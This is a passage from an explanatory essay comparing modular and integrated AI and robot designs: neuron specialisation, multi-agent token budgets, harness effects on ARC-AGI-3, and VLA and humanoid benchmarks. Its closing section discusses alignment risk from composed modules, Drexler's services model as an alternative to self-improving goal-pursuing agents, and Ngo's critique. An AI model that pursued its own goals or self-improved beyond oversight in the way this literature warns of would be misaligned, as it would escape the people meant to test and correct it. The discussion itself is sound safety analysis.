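If a neuron's activity falls from 2 to 0.5 and $g_i$ is 0.4, the neuron scores 0.6. A neuron that changes a lot but has no effect on the answer scores zero.

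The sets of top neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for two tasks in the same domain, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When Han and colleagues grouped the tasks using only these overlaps, they recovered the four domains fairly closely. To check that the neurons mattered, they took the top neurons for one task and replaced their activity with values from the alternative version of the problem, then tested the model on a different task:

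| Domain of the altered neurons | Drop in accuracy, same domain | Drop in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Altering the language neurons mostly produced grammatical mistakes and left the reasoning intact. Altering the physical-reasoning neurons led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

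Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, which could have produced the groups. Han and colleagues therefore tested GPT-2, an older, much weaker model that represents the meanings of words but couldn't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three types of reasoning. So the finer divisions seem to depend on a model being able to solve the problems. This doesn't show that the divisions make the model capable, since both could result from better training.

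Han and colleagues suggest that the specialisation reduces interference during training. Separate groups of neurons would also let a model use several kinds of reasoning at once, for instance when it predicts the end of a detective story.

Minsky's side can point out that even a network trained as a whole develops specialised parts. Those who favour integration can reply that the parts developed together, in one training run, on the single task of predicting text. The groups of neurons also aren't modules in the sense used here, because no limited interface separates them. Most of them are in the same layers, and each layer passes on everything its neurons produce.

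The specialisation is also partial, since an overlap of 12.9% means that even two tasks in the same domain mostly have different top neurons. Han and colleagues assigned many tasks to domains without brain scans of people doing those tasks, and they call these assignments hypotheses.

This method could help engineers decide where to divide a system. They could train one network on household errands, see which jobs rely on the same neurons, and then build a module for each group of jobs. The humanoid's five teams instead chose the module boundaries before anyone had trained the robot on an errand.

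### Teams of agents on the same budget

Companies often connect several language-model agents and give each a role, such as planning, searching or checking. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines a single-agent system as one in which all perception, reasoning and action happen in one loop. A multi-agent system has several such loops, a pattern of communication between them and a policy for organising their work.

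A team of agents can look better than a single agent just because it does more computation. If three agents each think for as long as one agent would, the team uses three times as many tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, removed this advantage by giving single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. On questions that require linking several facts, single agents consistently did as well as teams or better.

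They explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let $X$ be the correct answer, $Y$ everything that one agent has read, and $Z$ a message it writes to another agent using only $Y$. Then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises, and it may contain less. If one agent reads the robot's log and reports only that "the piece is not under the sofa", the next agent can't find out about the crunch underfoot.

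The argument assumes that a single agent makes perfect use of all the information it has. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up when the single agent uses that information poorly, or when the team gets more computation. An agent reading a week of household logs might overlook the crunch that an agent reading only the last ten minutes would notice.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* asks when a fixed budget is better spent on many agents than on one. A simplified calculation shows what this depends on. Suppose an agent with budget $B$ makes an estimate whose typical squared error is $cB^{-\beta}$, so a larger $\beta$ means that extra thinking helps more. Now split the budget equally among $n$ agents and average their estimates. If their errors are independent, the squared error is

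$$\frac{c}{n}\left(\frac{B}{n}\right)^{-\beta} = cB^{-\beta}\,n^{\beta-1}$$

With four agents, this is half the single agent's error if $\beta$ is 0.5, and twice the single agent's error if $\beta$ is 1.5. A team therefore does better when extra thinking helps little. But copies of one model may well make the same mistakes. If all four agents make identical errors, averaging doesn't reduce the error, and the team has twice the single agent's error even when $\beta$ is 0.5. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) also compares strengthening one agent with running many in parallel.

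Dividing a task among agents seems to lower performance most when each step depends on the last. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) reviews earlier results in which adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39–70%, and uncoordinated groups amplified earlier errors by up to 17.2 times. The search for the rook is partly such a task, because where the robot should look next depends on what it has just found. Work that splits into separate pieces, such as collecting figures from several companies' accounts, should be affected less.

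Adding agents can reduce the tokens each one uses, up to a point. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests on building web applications, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Beyond that, coordination overhead outweighed the savings. Total token use kept rising as agents were added, and token use doesn't measure how good the applications were.

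Engineers can also give the specialised instructions to a single agent instead of a team. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports that one agent with a library of skills could come close to a team's performance with far fewer tokens and less delay. However, the agent got worse at choosing skills once the library passed a certain size, mainly because some skills were easy to confuse. A robot with five hundred skills, for example, would be more likely to confuse "pick up a chess piece" with "pick up a small toy" than with "play the piano". Grouping the skills and having the agent choose in stages reduced the problem.

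The teams in all these studies are made up of language models that can read each other's messages. If even these teams lose performance when they divide up a reasoning problem, the humanoid's modules would probably lose more, because they have no common language.

### Coordination as a separate ability

*Organizing Intelligence* also explains mathematically why skilled members can make a poor team. Imas and colleagues distinguish competence (skill at particular tasks) from coordination (the ability to work well with others). Legg, who earlier helped define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals, here applies the idea to whole organisations.

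Their example has coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. A team's competence $L$ depends on its average scores $\bar{y}_1$ and $\bar{y}_2$:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

This formula penalises weakness in either skill. A team of only coders or only writers has a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill and has a competence of 5.

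Output per member then depends on the team's size $m$ and its average coordination score $\bar{y}_*$:

$$\frac{F}{m} = L\,e^{\phi m/(1+m)}\,(1+m)^{\bar{y}_*-1}$$

The exponential term is the benefit of dividing the work, which rises quickly and then levels off. The last term is the cost of coordinating more people. Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives the best size:

$$m^* = \frac{\phi}{1-\bar{y}_*} - 1$$

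With $\phi = 1.75$ and a coordination score of 0.75, the best team size is six. Competence doesn't appear in this formula, so making every member more skilled raises output but doesn't change the best size. If the coordination score rises above 1, larger teams always produce more per member, so there is no best size.

The model also includes coordinators, who score only 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination. A coordinator would come last in any test taken alone, but adding one to a team of three coders and three writers raises the team's total output from about 83 to 91. Likewise, testing each of the robot's modules separately would not measure the value of a program that does nothing useful by itself but gets the others to work together.

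The model is a set of assumptions and illustrative numbers, not an experiment, and Imas and colleagues call this formula somewhat ad hoc. By averaging the members' skills, it also assumes that a coder's knowledge can make up for a writer's lack of it, which the objection about narrow systems denies. If the average coordination score is close to zero, as it might be for five modules that nobody designed to work together, the best team size is below one and each new module lowers the average output.

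Copies of one AI model might coordinate much better than people, because they could pass each other complete working files and wouldn't have different career goals. Imas and colleagues think today's agents still coordinate poorly, and say that whether AI will pass the threshold of 1 is an empirical question.

### The same model with different software around it

The software around a model can change how general the model appears to be. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. Like the owner's invented card game, ARC-AGI-3 tests learning, although its games are simple and predictable.

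A language model needs a program called a harness to show it the game, pass on its moves and control what it keeps from one move to the next. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the same model with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

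| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort on OpenAI's Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort on the Standard harness. On the games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter runs were also more than three times as fast and used about half as many tokens.

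Neither harness supplies the rules of the games. They differ in how much of its earlier work the model can use later, so a harness acts as an interface between the model's past and present reasoning. Under the Standard harness, the model is like a robot that has to write itself a note after every move and then forgets everything else. The same model scored much higher when the harness preserved more of its earlier work.

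The harness can't explain the whole score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) described a similar change for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the Standard harness. Tripling that would give only about 23%, though OpenAI may have used a different set of games. So Astra seems to have been much better to begin with, and its 62.7% is the fair figure to compare with Sol's 7.8%. TNW notes that many reports, including its own, instead compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness.

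ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI, since the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a harness that let it run its own code. For a maze game, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving guards. A fourth program checked its predictions against what happened.

Much like the robot that builds its own module for a new card game, Astra made a set of narrow programs, connected them and revised them as it learned the rules. But a general-purpose model determined which programs the game needed and how they should fit together, work the five teams did not do.

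## Modular and integrated control compared in robots

Dividing a system into modules is riskier in a robot than in software, because the modules have to keep up with a moving body and some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, cannot be undone. Robots also have to handle rooms and objects that their builders never saw.

### From camera to motor

Roboticists have traditionally built a pipeline with three stages. Perception turns camera images into a description of the scene, planning turns the description into a series of movements, and control turns the movements into commands for the motors. In the five-module humanoid, the object recogniser, the route planner and the walking controller do these three jobs.

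A vision-language-action model, or VLA, replaces the stages with one trained network. RT-2 was an early example. Hochedel and Lalonde (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe how a later open-source one, OpenVLA, works:

1. As in PaLM-E, the system converts the camera picture into the form that a language model uses for words.
2. A language model with 7 billion adjustable settings reads the converted picture together with the instruction.
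3. The language model outputs seven numbers, which set the change in the hand's position and orientation and whether the gripper is open. Each number is one of 256 levels, and the developers reassigned the 256 least-used entries in the model's vocabulary to stand for them.

OpenVLA learns by predicting the recorded actions in demonstrations, much as a language model learns by predicting the next word. The training doesn't specify which part of the model should handle perception and which should handle planning. This is called end-to-end training because it adjusts the whole system, from raw input to final output.

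### How errors add up

Suppose the errand under the sofa passes through five stages: understanding the request, locating the piece, planning a path, walking and grasping. If each stage succeeds 95% of the time, the whole errand succeeds about 77% of the time:

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

This assumes that failures are independent and that the robot never recovers from them. If a dark room causes all the failures, they will tend to happen on the same errands, and the overall success rate could be as high as 95%. Recovery makes a larger difference: if the robot detects every failure and can retry each stage once with the same odds, each stage succeeds 99.75% of the time and the whole errand about 99%. But if the grasping module reports success when the hand is empty, the robot won't try again.

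An end-to-end network has no separate stages, but its errors still add up over time. A small mistake puts the hand in a position that no demonstration covered, so the next movement is likely to be worse. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) describes this drift as a well-known weakness of learning by imitation. If a network makes 100 decisions and each has a 1% chance of ruining the task, it will finish only about 37% of the time. Some networks therefore choose a short series of movements at once, which reduces the number of decisions that can go wrong.

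Which design is more reliable depends on how often each one fails in practice and how often it recovers, so arithmetic alone can't settle the question.

### Looking for a sofa in six homes

*Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (Gervet, Chintala and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways of finding an object in an unfamiliar home. A small wheeled robot had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. At each step it could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within a metre of the right kind of object after no more than 200 steps and 20 collisions.

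- **Classical:** a recogniser labels what the camera sees, and a program marks the labels on a floor map made of 5-centimetre squares. The robot heads for the nearest unexplored area until the target appears on the map, and a planner finds the way.
- **Modular learning:** everything is the same except that a trained network chooses where to explore. It has learned from the layouts of other homes where each kind of object is likely to be.
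- **End-to-end learning:** one network takes in the images, the recogniser's labels and the name of the target, and outputs the next step.

Each method made ten searches in each of six homes. Gervet and colleagues compared the results with success rates in simulated homes:

| Method | Simulation | Real homes |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| Modular learning | 81% | 90% |
| End-to-end learning | 77% | 23% |

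The end-to-end network did badly mainly because it had learned from simulated images, which don't look much like photographs. When Gervet and colleagues tested the recogniser alone, a version trained on simulated images scored 0.45 out of 1 on other simulated images but only 0.10 on real ones. An end-to-end network has to interpret real images at every step, so its mistakes accumulate. In the homes, the network often went back to places it had already searched, or detected the target but failed to stop near it.

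The modular system's exploration network had also trained in simulation, but it received only the map, not pictures. On the map, couches in simulated and real homes both appear as a patch of squares marked "couch". The recogniser that produced the labels had trained on real photographs, and the researchers could swap it in without retraining anything else.

The modular system did better in real homes than in simulation because the simulator had faults, such as objects too distorted to recognise and gaps in the floor too narrow to cross. Recognition errors caused more than half of the system's failures in simulation and none in the homes. Five of its six failures in the homes came from depth sensor errors, which mirrors and television screens can cause.

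The 77% and 23% success rates for end-to-end learning shouldn't be compared directly, because they come from different versions of the network. The version that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten of its searches in a real home, so Gervet and colleagues tested another version in all six homes. That version had scored only 48% in simulation, so its drop to 23% is still large, but smaller than a drop from 77%. The gap between modular learning and the classical method is only six searches out of sixty, so some of it may be due to chance.

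These results date from 2022, and the main cause of the end-to-end failures may not apply to newer systems such as VLAs, which start from networks trained on real photographs and then train on data from real robots. Gervet and colleagues recognised that real training data would avoid the problem, but considered it expensive and hard to collect for robots that move around. They didn't test an end-to-end network that received labelled images without the original pictures.

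The study shows that a thin interface can be an advantage. The map discarded colours, textures and lighting, and the exploration network worked better without them. But an interface can also discard something the robot needs, like the crunch underfoot in the earlier example. Here the program flattened everything into two dimensions, so the map lost the space under a couch. A robot with this interface could reliably find the couch but could not plan a search underneath it.

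### TiPToP and a trained policy

A more recent comparison, *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), tested a modular system against a much stronger end-to-end model. The modular system joined several pretrained models to a planner without training any of them further. The end-to-end model was a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 that had learned from 350 hours of demonstrations on the same type of robot arm.

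Given the instruction "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray", TiPToP works like this:

1. A camera on the robot's wrist takes a pair of pictures, and one network estimates how far away everything is.
2. Another network proposes ways to grip the objects.
3. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model trained on images and text, identifies the crackers among similar snacks and turns the instruction into a formal goal: one packet on each tray.
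4. A planner searches for movements that reach the goal without hitting anything. If a soda can blocks the crackers, every plan that grabs them directly fails, so the planner tries a longer one that moves the can first.
5. The arm carries out the plan without looking again.

Both systems attempted 165 trials across 28 table-top scenes:

| Type of task | TiPToP | π0.5 version |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: move one object | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
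| Irrelevant objects nearby | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Instruction needs interpreting, such as "the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Several steps | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All tasks | 98 of 165 | 55 of 165 |

The trained policy did slightly better on tasks that required little reasoning. TiPToP did much better when the robot had to choose the right object or put steps in order, presumably because it has a separate module for each.

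The size of the lead depends partly on who ran the test. When TiPToP's developers ran the trials on their own robot, TiPToP succeeded in 28 of 40 and the trained policy in 9. When a separate team at the University of Pennsylvania used another robot, TiPToP succeeded in 42 of 75 trials and the trained policy in 27. The Pennsylvania result is better evidence, although members of that team are also among the paper's authors. In the remaining 50 trials, which were simulated, TiPToP succeeded 28 times and the trained policy 19.

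The two systems also failed in different ways. TiPToP treats each object as a shape with no hollows, so it misjudged bananas, and in one simulated scene it failed all ten times while the trained policy succeeded nine times. TiPToP doesn't look again after planning, so it can't recover when something slips. The trained policy watches continuously and can retry a missed grasp, but it often hovered over objects without making progress. It failed every trial in four of the eight scenes where the instruction needed interpreting.

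Modularity also made the failures easier to trace. In a separate set of 173 trials, Shen and colleagues found the cause of each of the 55 failures:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Missed or unstable grasp | 31 |
| Wrong estimate of an object's shape | 13 |
| Object missed or located wrongly | 6 |
| No plan found in time | 5 |

If a second attempt succeeded after half of the failed grasps, overall success would rise from 68% to about 77% without any improvement to the pretrained models. An engineer with a failing end-to-end policy has no such list of failures and would usually have to collect more demonstrations.

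Results were more mixed in a larger simulated benchmark, with 9,000 attempts at picking up and placing objects. TiPToP succeeded in 46.1% of attempts, ahead of every system that hadn't trained on data from the benchmark's simulators. The π0.5 version succeeded in 13.6%. But the best VLA that had trained on such data reached 60.1%. A modular system seems to have the advantage until someone collects suitable training data, after which it can fall behind.

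TiPToP is the strongest evidence so far that connected modules can outperform an integrated system, since its parts came from different developers and stayed frozen. It is weaker evidence that narrow modules are enough, because it relies on Gemini, a broad model, to interpret requests, much as SayCan relied on a language model. TiPToP's skills are also limited. An engineer had to add the ability to wipe a whiteboard, which took less than a day and required no changes to the existing perception and execution software.

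### Language models that call robot commands

A general-purpose AI model can also operate a robot directly, by calling commands as a software agent calls its tools. In *Embodied-Harness*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra five commands for a robot arm: move the hand, rotate it, point it in a standard direction, open or close the gripper, and return to the starting position. Ordinary geometry software calculates the joint angles. After each command, the model receives new pictures and decides what to do next.

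A second agent reviews the attempts for causes of failure and writes advice for the next round. The models' settings never change. On 50 simulated tasks with varied surroundings, the system scored 82.4%. The best VLA in the comparison scored 67.9%, and the best world-action model, which predicts both the movements and what the camera will see next, scored 75.5%.

Those competing systems were trained on a full set of demonstrations, while Astra had none. But the 82.4% came after four rounds of trying the tasks and revising the advice. Before any revision, the success rate was 59.2%, lower than the best VLA's. Chollet's measure of intelligence would take this practice into account.

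Fan and colleagues also tested their system on a set of long tasks with one component replaced or removed, keeping the available arm commands the same. The full system succeeded 59.5% of the time. Replacing Astra with Qwen3.8-Max, the best openly available model they tried, lowered this to 29.0%. Keeping Astra but removing the memory of what had happened during the current attempt lowered it to 32.1%. The central model and the software that recorded its progress therefore both mattered a great deal.

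On a real arm, the system succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 12 for π0.5. The system's developers ran the trials, which covered only three tasks, all involving arranging, placing or stacking things.

Models of this kind still have trouble with precise physical work. In *VLMs are Native Action Models*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew the robot hand's directions of movement onto the picture from its wrist camera, so that a model trained on images and text could choose movements without learning from robot data. The robot grasped a cucumber 93.3% of the time and folded a towel 33.3%. It generally failed at harder tasks, such as opening a laptop or hanging a cup on a peg.

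The comparison with π0.5 depended on how many demonstrations it had received. With ten, it grasped the cucumber 70% of the time and never folded the towel. With fifty, it grasped the cucumber every time and folded the towel 80% of the time. For a household robot, this suggests using a trained policy for daily jobs and a general model with simple commands for unplanned ones. The robot would then need a way to tell which kind of job it had been given.

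### How humanoids divide the work

A humanoid must also stay upright. According to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, traditional systems use separate controllers for walking and handling objects, so the robot walks, stops, steadies itself, grasps and then walks again. The company Figure tried to remove this division. Its *Introducing Helix 02* describes a "single neural system" that controls the whole body from camera images.

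In Figure's demonstration, a humanoid unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes without help. When its hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. This would be difficult for the five-module humanoid, because its walking controller receives no information about what the hands are holding and isn't designed to use a foot as a tool.

The "single system" nevertheless has three parts that run at different speeds. The rates below for Systems 1 and 0 come from *Introducing Helix 02*, Alex Knowledge Base's notes on Figure's technical description. The rate for System 2 comes from another summary, *Figure Helix*, and applies to the original 2025 Helix, which controlled only the upper body.

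| Part | Job | Updates per second | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 2 | Interprets the scene and the request, and puts behaviours in order | 7–9 | Lists of numbers, to System 1 |
| System 1 | Chooses positions for every joint | 200 | Joint targets, to System 0 |
| System 0 | Keeps balance and handles contact | 1,000 | Commands to the motors |

If System 2 still updates about eight times a second, System 0 sends about 125 commands between updates. A robot that starts to slip can't wait that long for System 2, so System 0 has to react by itself. This fits Simon's account of nearly independent parts, since balance changes within milliseconds and goals change over seconds.

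Figure trained the slow and fast networks together in the original Helix, but System 0 learned from a different source. Aigazine's *Figure unveils Helix 02* reports that System 0 trained on more than 1,000 hours of human movement and in over 200,000 simulated environments, and that it replaced about 109,000 lines of hand-written code.

Other developers have chosen similar divisions. NVIDIA's GR00T N1 (2025) pairs an image-and-language model that updates about 10 times a second with a network that produces movements 120 times a second. NVIDIA trained the two together. Physical Intelligence's π0 attaches a movement network with 300 million parameters to an image-and-language network with 3 billion, and can send up to 50 commands a second. The parts of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 are more loosely connected, because its planning model sends instructions in ordinary language.

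All these designs divide the work differently from the five-module robot, whose five teams gave each subject, such as chess, speech or walking, its own module. The humanoid companies have mostly divided the work by speed, and the same slow network handles towels, toys and dishwashers. A new household job needs new training data, but not a new connection between modules. The parts can also exchange long lists of numbers whose meaning they learned together, instead of labels such as "chess piece".

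### Which parts have to be trained together

*HuGE*, a humanoid project by Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), directly tests frozen and retrained parts. At each step, a VLA sends 66 numbers to the rest of the robot. Sixty-four describe a whole-body movement for SONIC, a separately trained controller that turns them into joint commands. The other two open and close the hands.

Liu and colleagues built three versions of the VLA, based on designs by NVIDIA, Physical Intelligence and the developers of OpenVLA. They trained each version in three ways. In the first, they froze the pretrained image-and-language network and trained only the part that outputs movements. In the second, they allowed limited changes to the pretrained network, and in the third they retrained all of it. They tested each version on seven simulated tasks, including opening a door and sitting on a sofa.

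| Design | Frozen | Limited changes | All retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0% | 16.2% | 55.0% |
| NVIDIA | 24.0% | 34.0% | 58.3% |
| Physical Intelligence | 30.2% | 41.0% | 60.2% |

This is good evidence for joint training. The frozen network had learned to describe pictures and answer questions, and its output apparently lacked much of the information needed to control a robot's movements. TiPToP avoided this problem by using its frozen models only for tasks they already did well, such as naming objects and estimating distances, and using a planner for the movements.

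The body controller, however, came from earlier work, and the VLA learned to produce the signals that controller already accepted, much as PaLM-E's image encoder adapted to a frozen language model. The humanoid's engineers might be able to keep the walking controller unchanged if they could retrain whatever sends it instructions.

A real robot still had trouble combining its skills. It had to pick up a cola bottle, turn, walk to a bin and crouch to drop the bottle in. Trained on 110 demonstrations recorded on the robot, it succeeded in 13 of 30 trials. When Liu and colleagues added 400 recordings of people doing the task, edited to replace the human hands with robot hands, it succeeded in 20. Half of the remaining failures happened while the robot was picking up the bottle, when it sometimes lost its balance, partly because its hands were heavy.

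### When the home, object or task is new

Figure ran its most ambitious test so far in September 2026, using Helix 2.5. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) describes the test. The robot visited 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. Figure had collected no data in these homes, and none of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the training data for the three tasks. The robot had to complete the whole task within a time limit, and any intervention for safety counted as a failure.

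Helix 2.5 succeeded in 56% of the attempts. An identical network without prior training on Index, Figure's large collection of recordings of human behaviour, succeeded in 9%. In *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, the Kommersant columnist Леви reports 237 successes in 420 attempts for Helix 2.5 and a rate of 8.3% for the network without Index.

The 56% success rate is more impressive than it may sound because the rules were strict. Tidying meant putting 13 to 15 toys in a basket, and a robot that handled each toy correctly 96% of the time would put away all 14 toys only about 56% of the time. The test also showed a clear advance over Helix 02, which, according to Infobae, depended on data from the places where it would work.

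But the experiment compared two versions of one integrated system, so it shows the value of broad experience, not whether a modular robot would have done better or worse in the same homes. The results also come from Figure, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody has independently reviewed them.

Other developers report similar success rates on new objects. In *RLDX-1 Technical Report*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested their own VLA, RLDX-1, on a humanoid. It succeeded 54.2% of the time with unfamiliar objects and equally often on tasks they classed as unseen, compared with 37.5% and 45.8% for π0.5. On another humanoid, in tasks that required memory, touch or reacting to movement, RLDX-1 succeeded 86.8% of the time, while π0.5 and a newer version of GR00T succeeded about 40% of the time.

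Kim and colleagues attribute much of this gap to parts they added for memory, motion, and touch and force sensing. So integration doesn't make up for a missing signal. A VLA that received only camera images would also fail to detect the crunch and the bump from the crushed rook.

TiPToP, Embodied-Harness, HuGE and RLDX-1 all scored higher than π0.5 or a version of it, but in each case the winning system's developers reported the result, which weakens the comparison. They had more reason to set up their own system well than to spend weeks adjusting a rival's.

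Researchers who weren't promoting a system of their own have found VLAs harder to use. When Hochedel and Lalonde tried to adapt OpenVLA to an industrial arm, its predictions looked promising on recorded data, but it behaved unstably on the real robot. They blamed a combination of causes, including data quality, inconsistent image processing, poorly synchronised signals, and confusion about which directions the numbers referred to. These are mostly interface problems. End-to-end training removes the interfaces inside a network, but the network still has to exchange signals with a particular camera and arm.

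Zhang and colleagues tested three VLAs and one specialist policy on a real two-armed robot. The specialist, which they trained from scratch for each task, was the most stable under familiar conditions. π0 adapted best when they changed the objects or the layout. The robot repeatedly missed objects by a small margin, let go too early or lost track of a long task. Earlier studies they cite found that success fell by 20–70% when the objects, layouts or camera angles were new.

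These tests cover older models than Helix 2.5, and newer ones may well do better. Nobody outside Figure seems to have repeated the company's test, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement others could reproduce.

### Housework and general intelligence

Even a perfect score in Figure's 30 homes wouldn't show general intelligence. Figure had trained the robot for each of the three jobs, so only the homes and objects were new. In Chollet's terms, the results are evidence of flexibility within one domain. Genbeta's *Brett Adcock, CEO de Figure AI y joven gurú de la IA* points out that scoring 56% on these tasks doesn't mean the robot can do more than half of all housework.

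Figure also seems to have used a separate fixed version of the network for each job. All three versions came from one broadly trained model, which probably made each much easier to produce. But if every new job needs its own data and version, the owner still has to wait for the engineers, as with module 501 for the card game. A single version that could do all three jobs would avoid some of this, but it would be little evidence that the robot could do a fourth.

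The errand under the sofa combines abilities that the tests measured separately. Helix can walk and handle objects in an unfamiliar room, but Figure's test included no questions about chess. Astra could probably answer the chess question and work out that a coin can replace the piece, but Fan and colleagues had it operate an arm, not a body that could fall over. Connecting Astra to Helix might well produce a robot that could do the whole errand. That robot would be modular, but both modules would be far broader than a chess engine or a route planner.

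Researchers could use the same towels to get closer to testing general intelligence. They could give the robot a single demonstration of a fold that isn't in its training data and count how many attempts it needs to do the fold reliably. They could repeat this with jobs less and less like folding, and compare the robot with a person who got the same demonstration.

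## What composition means for safety

A robot that could do the whole errand under the sofa could also do harmful things that none of its modules could do alone, so the dispute about narrow systems matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

If the modules in a robot can influence one another, the robot may have abilities, and perhaps aims, that no test of a single module would reveal. If they never could, engineers could check each module separately, and a robot built from safe modules would be nearly as safe as its parts, apart from accidents that come from sharing a body.

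### A blanket on the floor

Suppose the owner asks the five-module robot, with its modules now connected, to fetch a cup from the kitchen. The cat is asleep under a blanket in the robot's path.

| Module | Specification | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Speech system | Turn speech into text | Passes on the request correctly |
| Object recogniser | Name and locate visible objects | Reports a blanket, in the right place |
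| Route planner | Find the shortest path over ground the robot can walk on | Crosses the blanket, as it would cross a rug |
| Walking controller | Follow the path and stay upright on soft or uneven ground | Presses down harder when the blanket gives way |
| Chess engine | Choose good moves | Nothing |

The robot badly injures the cat even though every module met its specification. The recogniser can't hurt anything by itself, and neither can the planner, which only plots a route on a map. The walking controller passed its tests, but there were no cats in the test hall.

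The camera images may well have shown the blanket rising and falling, but the recogniser could output only a name and a position. This limit caused the accident, so the weaker version of the objection, that connected modules exchange too little information, is no reassurance about safety.

Engineers can make the planner avoid blankets once they know about the problem, but finding such problems beforehand is hard. If each of the five modules has 1,000 situations to test, testing them separately takes 5,000 tests. Testing every combination takes

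$$1{,}000^5 = 10^{15}$$

tests, which at a thousand per second would last more than 30,000 years. Most of the combinations are irrelevant, so engineers would test a sample, but they would have to guess which ones matter.

### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that building AI from separate parts can also make it safer. Many writers on AI risk had pictured a superintelligence as a single agent that improves itself and pursues its own goals. Drexler instead expected broad abilities to come from a large collection of services, a model he called Comprehensive AI Services. Rohin Shah, in his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, defines a service as a system that delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

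Knowing a lot about the world doesn't by itself give a system plans to act on it. Drexler's example is a superhuman translation service, which might need deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering but would still only turn one text into another and then stop.

The collection is comprehensive because one of its services develops new services. If the owner invents a card game, a development service builds module 501, so the robot doesn't have to learn the game by itself. Drexler says the "C" in his model's name is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. In Chollet's terms, the robot's modules could all remain skill programs, while the development service would have the ability to acquire skills.

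One of Drexler's main safety arguments is for keeping the process that develops new abilities separate from the abilities themselves. A self-improving agent would contain both and keep changing, whereas a finished service can stay fixed while people test it. Developers can still improve the service by releasing new versions, much as a carmaker can train a better driving system on data from all its cars.

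He also argues that optimising a system for a bounded task narrows its behaviour, because anything that doesn't help with the task wastes resources. He writes that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". Shah doubts that this fully answers the usual worry, which is about systems that learn or plan while running, possibly using external memory.

Drexler also argues that a collection of agents need not behave as one agent. By a standard theorem, an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if it maximises the expected value of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A single service might fit this description, with a utility function that covers only its current task. But there is no standard way to merge several agents' utility functions into one.

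A small example shows why. Suppose three planners vote on routes A, B and C:

| Planner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No utility function can represent these majority preferences, because A would need a higher number than B, B than C, and C than A.

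Drexler sees disagreement between services as useful, since one service can propose a plan and a rival can look for faults in it. The argument shows that a group of rational agents needn't be a rational agent itself, but not that the group is harmless. The robot that stepped on the cat did harm without pursuing any goal of its own.

### Pressure towards a single agent

Even if services are safer, people might abandon them for something that works better. Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agrees that AI services will probably replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. But he thinks Drexler faces a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

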